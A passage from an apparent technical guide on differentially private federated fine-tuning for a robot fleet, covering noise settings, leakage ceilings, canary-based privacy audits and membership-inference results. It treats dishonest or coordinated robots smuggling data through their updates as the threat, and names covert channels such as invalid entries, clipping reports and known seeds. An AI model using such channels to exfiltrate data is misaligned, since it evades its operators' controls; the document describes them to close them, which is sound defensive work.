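The table compares an adapter of 10 million parameters with one of 10,000. Progress is relative to training without noise and uses the simplified estimate 1/(1 + NSR²). The last column assumes that all 1,000 robots send one hidden message.

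| Exported parameters | Noise added to | z | NSR | Progress | Ceiling for one robot, per round | Ceiling for a coordinated fleet, per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | the sum | 0.49 | 1.55 | 29% | 3 bits | 2.5 million bits |
| 10 million | each update | 0.49 | 49 | 0.04% | 3 bits | 3,000 bits |
| 10,000 | the sum | 0.49 | 0.05 | 99.8% | 3 bits | 44,000 bits |
| 10,000 | the sum | 4.9 | 0.49 | 81% | 0.03 bits | 12,000 bits |
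| 10,000 | each update | 0.49 | 1.55 | 29% | 3 bits | 3,000 bits |

The large adapter with per-robot noise is useless here, because it would take a million robots to bring its NSR down to 1.55. With noise on the sum, the large adapter suits tasks that 10,000 parameters can't capture, possibly including much of imitation learning. But a coordinated fleet could then leak 31 megabytes over 100 rounds, so the operator needs good reason to think that the robots either aren't coordinating or share no secret worth protecting.

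The small adapter with per-robot noise suits an operator who trusts nobody outside the site. It has the same NSR as the large adapter with noise on the sum, but its ceiling on covert leakage from a coordinated fleet is about 800 times lower.

If the operator trusts a machine to combine the updates, the small adapter can tolerate much more noise. At z = 4.9, one robot can leak at most 3 bits over the whole run instead of 300, and the model still learns faster than with per-robot noise. Raising z to 15.5 would bring the NSR back to 1.55 and lower the fleet's leakage ceiling to 2,500 bits per round. With such a machine, this setup is the best choice whenever 10,000 parameters are enough.

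A model can learn at an NSR of 1.55, given enough rounds. In *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023) trained a word predictor with 4.1 million parameters, combining updates from 167 simulated users in each of 2,048 rounds. It predicted 25.3% of words correctly without noise, 23.1% with a noise multiplier of 0.102 (an NSR of 1.2) and 21.5% with a multiplier of 0.184 (an NSR of 2.2). A robot fleet with only 100 rounds needs to start with a model that already works fairly well.

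### The order of work

1. Set the total number of bits that each robot may leak and the number of rounds, here 300 bits and 100 rounds.
2. Compute the noise multiplier: z = 0.85 × √(100/300) = 0.49.
3. Compute the NSR and the ceiling for a coordinated fleet. If either is too high, export fewer parameters, add robots or move the noise to the sum. Lowering z would break the limit from step 1.
4. Simulate the whole run on data that isn't sensitive, with the same noise. Choose the clip norm and the learning rate here, then freeze them.
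5. Test the gateway with artificial updates.
6. Start exporting, and have the gateway refuse to export after round 100.

The number of rounds must be chosen first because the noise level depends on it. Google DeepMind's *Tutorial of DP-SGD LoRA fine-tuning Gemma3 in Keras on SAMSum dataset* (2025) uses the same order for ordinary private training. Its software calculates the noise from the planned number of steps and stops with an error if training continues past that number. Stopping early is safe, but the run will have had more noise than it needed.

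In the tutorial's example, a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model learns to summarize chat conversations by training a LoRA adapter. The privacy budget is ε = 4. The model's score for word overlap with human summaries rises from 0.341 to 0.487, versus 0.512 without noise, so private training keeps 85% of the gain. The run takes only about 43 steps, each on 1,024 conversations. However, the budget covers single conversations, and the software adds noise once to the whole batch.

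For the simulation in step 4, the operator can simulate 50 robots instead of 1,000, average their clipped updates and add noise directly to the average, matching the amount that 1,000 robots would leave there. With per-robot noise at z = 0.49, that noise has a standard deviation of 0.49C/√1,000, or 0.0155C, on each value. McKenna and colleagues used the same shortcut to imitate very large batches. Public robot recordings or a physics simulator can supply the data, though a simulation that is easier than the real site will make the setting look better than it is.

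### Signs that the model is not learning

The operator should repeat the simulation with several random seeds, so that both the noise and the order of the data change. If the loss ends about where it started, or falls by less than it varies between seeds, the noise may be too large for the model to learn from the updates. A run with clipping but no noise shows whether the noise is the cause. If the model still fails to learn, the problem is the clip norm, the learning rate or the choice of parameters.

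A gain can also come from how the recordings happened to be divided among the robots. To check, the operator can shuffle the recordings among the simulated robots and train again. Shuffling makes the robots more alike, which should make a common skill easier to learn. If the gain vanishes, it probably came from a few unusual robots or from luck. As a second control, the operator can pair each camera image with the wrong action. If the model still seems to improve, it isn't learning the task from the recordings.

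If the gateway clips nearly every update, the clip norm may be low enough to distort the average. But a model can still learn under heavy clipping, as one does in Google DeepMind's example, where a clip norm of 0.001 probably shortens nearly every contribution. A clip norm that few updates reach adds more noise than the ceiling requires.

The operator should measure the share of clipped updates in the simulation, because once real exports begin, each gateway's report of whether it clipped its update could carry one extra bit per round, on top of the permitted 3. Testing the new shared model on public tasks leaks nothing more, because the model contains only values that already include the noise.

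### Planting markers

Calculations alone can't show that the gateway's software adds the right noise. For per-robot noise, the operator can check this by feeding the gateway a known update and subtracting the clipped version from the output, which leaves only the noise. If the update has 10,000 values, one test measures the noise's standard deviation to within about 1%. The operator can also test the clipping with an update whose norm is a thousand times the clipping limit, and send the same update twice to see whether the gateway draws fresh noise each time.

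When the noise is added to the sum, nobody sees an individual noised update, so the test needs canaries, which are artificial records or updates that an auditor plants in training and later tries to detect. Andrew and colleagues designed such a test for federated learning. Each canary participant picks a random direction and sends an update of length C in that direction whenever it takes part. The auditor measures how closely the published result lines up with each canary's direction.

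This works because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular, so the canaries barely interfere with each other or with the honest updates. The auditor also knows how closely an unused direction would align by chance, because the cosine of the angle has a standard deviation of 1/√d for d parameters, or 0.01 when d is 10,000. The more closely the planted directions align compared with chance, the higher the estimate of ε.

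Andrew and colleagues first tried the method on a single noised sum with a noise multiplier of 0.54, which gives a ceiling of 2.5 bits for one participant. The exact ε was 10.0 at a δ of one in a million. In 50 simulations with 10,000 parameters and 100 canaries, the estimates of ε averaged 9.89, with a standard deviation of 0.71. With 10 million parameters and about 3,200 canaries, they averaged 10.0, with a standard deviation of 0.10. The method is therefore accurate for both adapter sizes in the worked case.

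They also planted 1,000 canaries among the word predictor's 341,000 users, changing the model's accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. In one run, every user took part once at a noise multiplier of 0.0496. This exposes a user about as much as 100 rounds at 0.49, because repeating a message 100 times makes it ten times as clear. The calculated limit was ε = 300. An auditor who saw every combined update estimated 382, while one who saw only the final model estimated 2. Outsiders to an isolated site may see every round's export, so the operator should test with an auditor who sees every combined update.

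### Audits in one training run

Older audits trained a model hundreds or thousands of times, with and without a canary. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski's *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (2023) reduced this to one run by planting many canaries at once. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and guesses the flips from the result. If δ is negligible, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% at ε = 1 and 98% at ε = 4.

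Suppose the auditor guesses 1,000 coin flips and gets 800 right. This shows with 95% confidence that ε is at least about 1.2. If the software's stated limit was ε = 1, it has a fault. Steinke and colleagues tested an image classifier with a calculated limit of ε = 4 and showed that ε was at least 1.8.

Later methods get closer to the calculated limit. Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, keep each canary's exact score instead of turning it into a yes-or-no guess. When the calculated limit was 8, their audit gave about 6.7, while the original method gave 3.3 and an improved version gave 4.7. Their bound assumes that the scores follow a bell curve and that ordinary training data hardly affects the canaries' directions. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (2026) describes a way to audit models that are already public by comparing training data with other data and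 correcting for differences between the two.

### Why passing an audit does not prove a ceiling

An audit measures how much one attack recovers, and a better attack might recover more. Finding more leakage than the calculation allows means something is wrong, but finding less may mean either that the system is sound or that the attack is weak. Only a proof can provide the upper bound, which holds only if the software satisfies the proof's assumptions.

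For Andrew and colleagues' word predictor, the calculated limit at a noise multiplier of 0.2317 was ε = 30, but they estimated ε at 2.7 even with every update visible. Their test looked for the strongest trace of a canary in any of 2,048 rounds, whereas the calculated limit allows for an attacker who knows which round to examine, as a dishonest robot's accomplice could.

Audits also use simpler messages than a dishonest robot could. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2025) treats each canary as one bit (present or absent) sent through a noisy channel. At z = 0.49, the best possible guess from a single noised update is right about 85% of the time, which conveys 0.38 bits. Even a perfect audit of this kind would therefore demonstrate only about an eighth of the 3 bits the ceiling allows.

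Some published audits have the opposite problem and overstate the leakage. An auditor has to choose how high a canary's score must be to count as "present". Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, found that many auditors try several thresholds and report the highest result, which is partly due to luck. In simulations where the true leakage was known, bounds with a claimed error rate of 5% were too high in up to 19.4% of cases. Dorseuil and colleagues' corrections to five earlier audits with this fault lowered the bounds by 5% to 93%, including a 13% drop for Steinke and colleagues' method at a calculated limit of 8. An operator can avoid this overstatement by choosing the threshold in advance or on a separate group of canaries.

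### What known attacks recover

Researchers have also tested how well attacks work on honest training data. Most of these tests use membership inference, in which the attacker tries to tell whether a record was in the training set. A common score is AUC, the chance that the attack ranks a random training record above a random outside record. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect attack gives 1.

In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Pythia 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in four ways. These included LoRA, which trained about 1 million parameters, head tuning (the last layer only), which trained 100 million, and prefix tuning, which adds trainable values in front of the input and trained 130 million. The table shows the average AUC of their strongest attack, in which the attacker trains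 a comparison model on similar data.

| Method | Unfamiliar text: no noise | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 | Text like the pretraining data: no noise | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| LoRA | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Prefix tuning | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Head only | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

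LoRA did best or nearly best in every noised column. Attackers who could compare against only the public pretrained model did much worse, with average scores of 0.50 to 0.58 at ε = 8.

The scores at ε = 0.1 only weakly support Marek and colleagues' advice to keep ε below 0.1. If the training records and the outside records were otherwise alike, a correct guarantee at that level would keep the AUC below about 0.55. Scores of 0.7 and above therefore point to some other difference between the two groups, to the choice of the best attack settings, or to a software fault.

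Marek and colleagues also planted secrets in the training data and measured how high the model ranked them among other candidates. At ε = 0.1, the ranking was close to random. They give conflicting accounts of prefix tuning, calling it the most vulnerable method in their results and the least vulnerable in their discussion.

Du, Liu and Cao (2025), in *Can Differentially Private Fine-tuning LLMs Protect Against Privacy Attacks?*, planted a secret code in about 0.25% of the training texts for two GPT-2 models. Without noise, the models could reproduce the whole code after full fine-tuning or LoRA. Even weak protection at ε = 50 greatly reduced this. Membership inference without noise reached an AUC of 0.98 with full fine-tuning and more than 0.8 with LoRA. Noise cut the AUC to about 0.58 for every method, and lowering ε further made little difference. *Membership Inference Attacks Against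 Fine-tuned Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports similar AUCs for diffusion language models with private LoRA, 0.512 at ε = 1 and 0.548 at ε = 10.

Low scores may partly reflect weak attacks. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents a stronger attack that focuses on the words a model predicts wrongly. The attack detected 83% of training records after full fine-tuning but 1.5% after LoRA.

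These results don't apply to the fleet in the worked case. At z = 0.49, a robot that exports in all 100 rounds has an ε of about 300, a far weaker privacy guarantee than any of the private settings above. A limit of 300 bits can stop a robot from smuggling out a map but still let an attacker work out whether that robot took part, so an operator who also wants to protect the people in the recordings needs more noise. LoRA's good scores also don't lower the ceiling on covert leakage.

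### Faults that void the ceiling

A flaw in sampling, clipping or noise can raise the real leakage above the calculated level, as *UniAud* (2025) points out. The tests above catch only some of these flaws.

Software generates random numbers from a starting value called a seed, and anyone who knows the seed and the program can reproduce the noise. Google DeepMind's example passes a fixed seed of 0 to its privacy settings, which is convenient in a tutorial, but in a gateway it would let an attacker who knew the seed remove the noise. An audit wouldn't detect this, because noise from a known seed still has the right distribution. The gateway can prevent it by using a cryptographic random number generator with a secret seed, taken from a hardware source and kept out of logs and backups.

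**Rounding in the noise.** Computers store decimal numbers with limited precision, so a noise generator can produce only certain values. Adding them to 0.3 and to 0.4 gives different sets of possible results. If a result is possible from only one of the two, the receiver can identify the original value with certainty, however strong the noise is. Discrete Gaussian noise prevents this. The gateway rounds the update to whole-number steps, ensures its length is still at most C, and adds whole-number noise drawn with exact arithmetic. This gives the same ρ as ordinary Gaussian noise, so the ceiling stays at 0.72/z² bits. If many gateways each add a share of the noise, the total is only approximately a discrete Gaussian, and the calculation needs a small correction.

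Some values can escape clipping because the training program may treat them separately, such as the network's running averages. A robot could also put "infinity" or "not a number" in its update. Such entries can survive both clipping and noise, and their positions could spell out a message. The gateway should accept only a list of fixed length, replace every invalid entry with zero, clip the whole list at once, and check its length again before adding noise.

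**Settings tuned on the protected data.** *LLM-CEG* (Mivule, 2026) proposes fine-tuning a model, attacking it, adjusting ε and retraining on the same data until both privacy and accuracy are good enough. The prototype used artificial medical records, so it put nobody at risk. On real data, every repetition leaks more. In the worked case, ten trial runs of 100 rounds each would raise the total from 300 bits per robot to 3,000. Even if the trials stay inside the site, the final choice among 16 settings, which has no noise added, can leak 4 bits. The operator should therefore tune on public or simulated data, or count every trial and choice towards the total.
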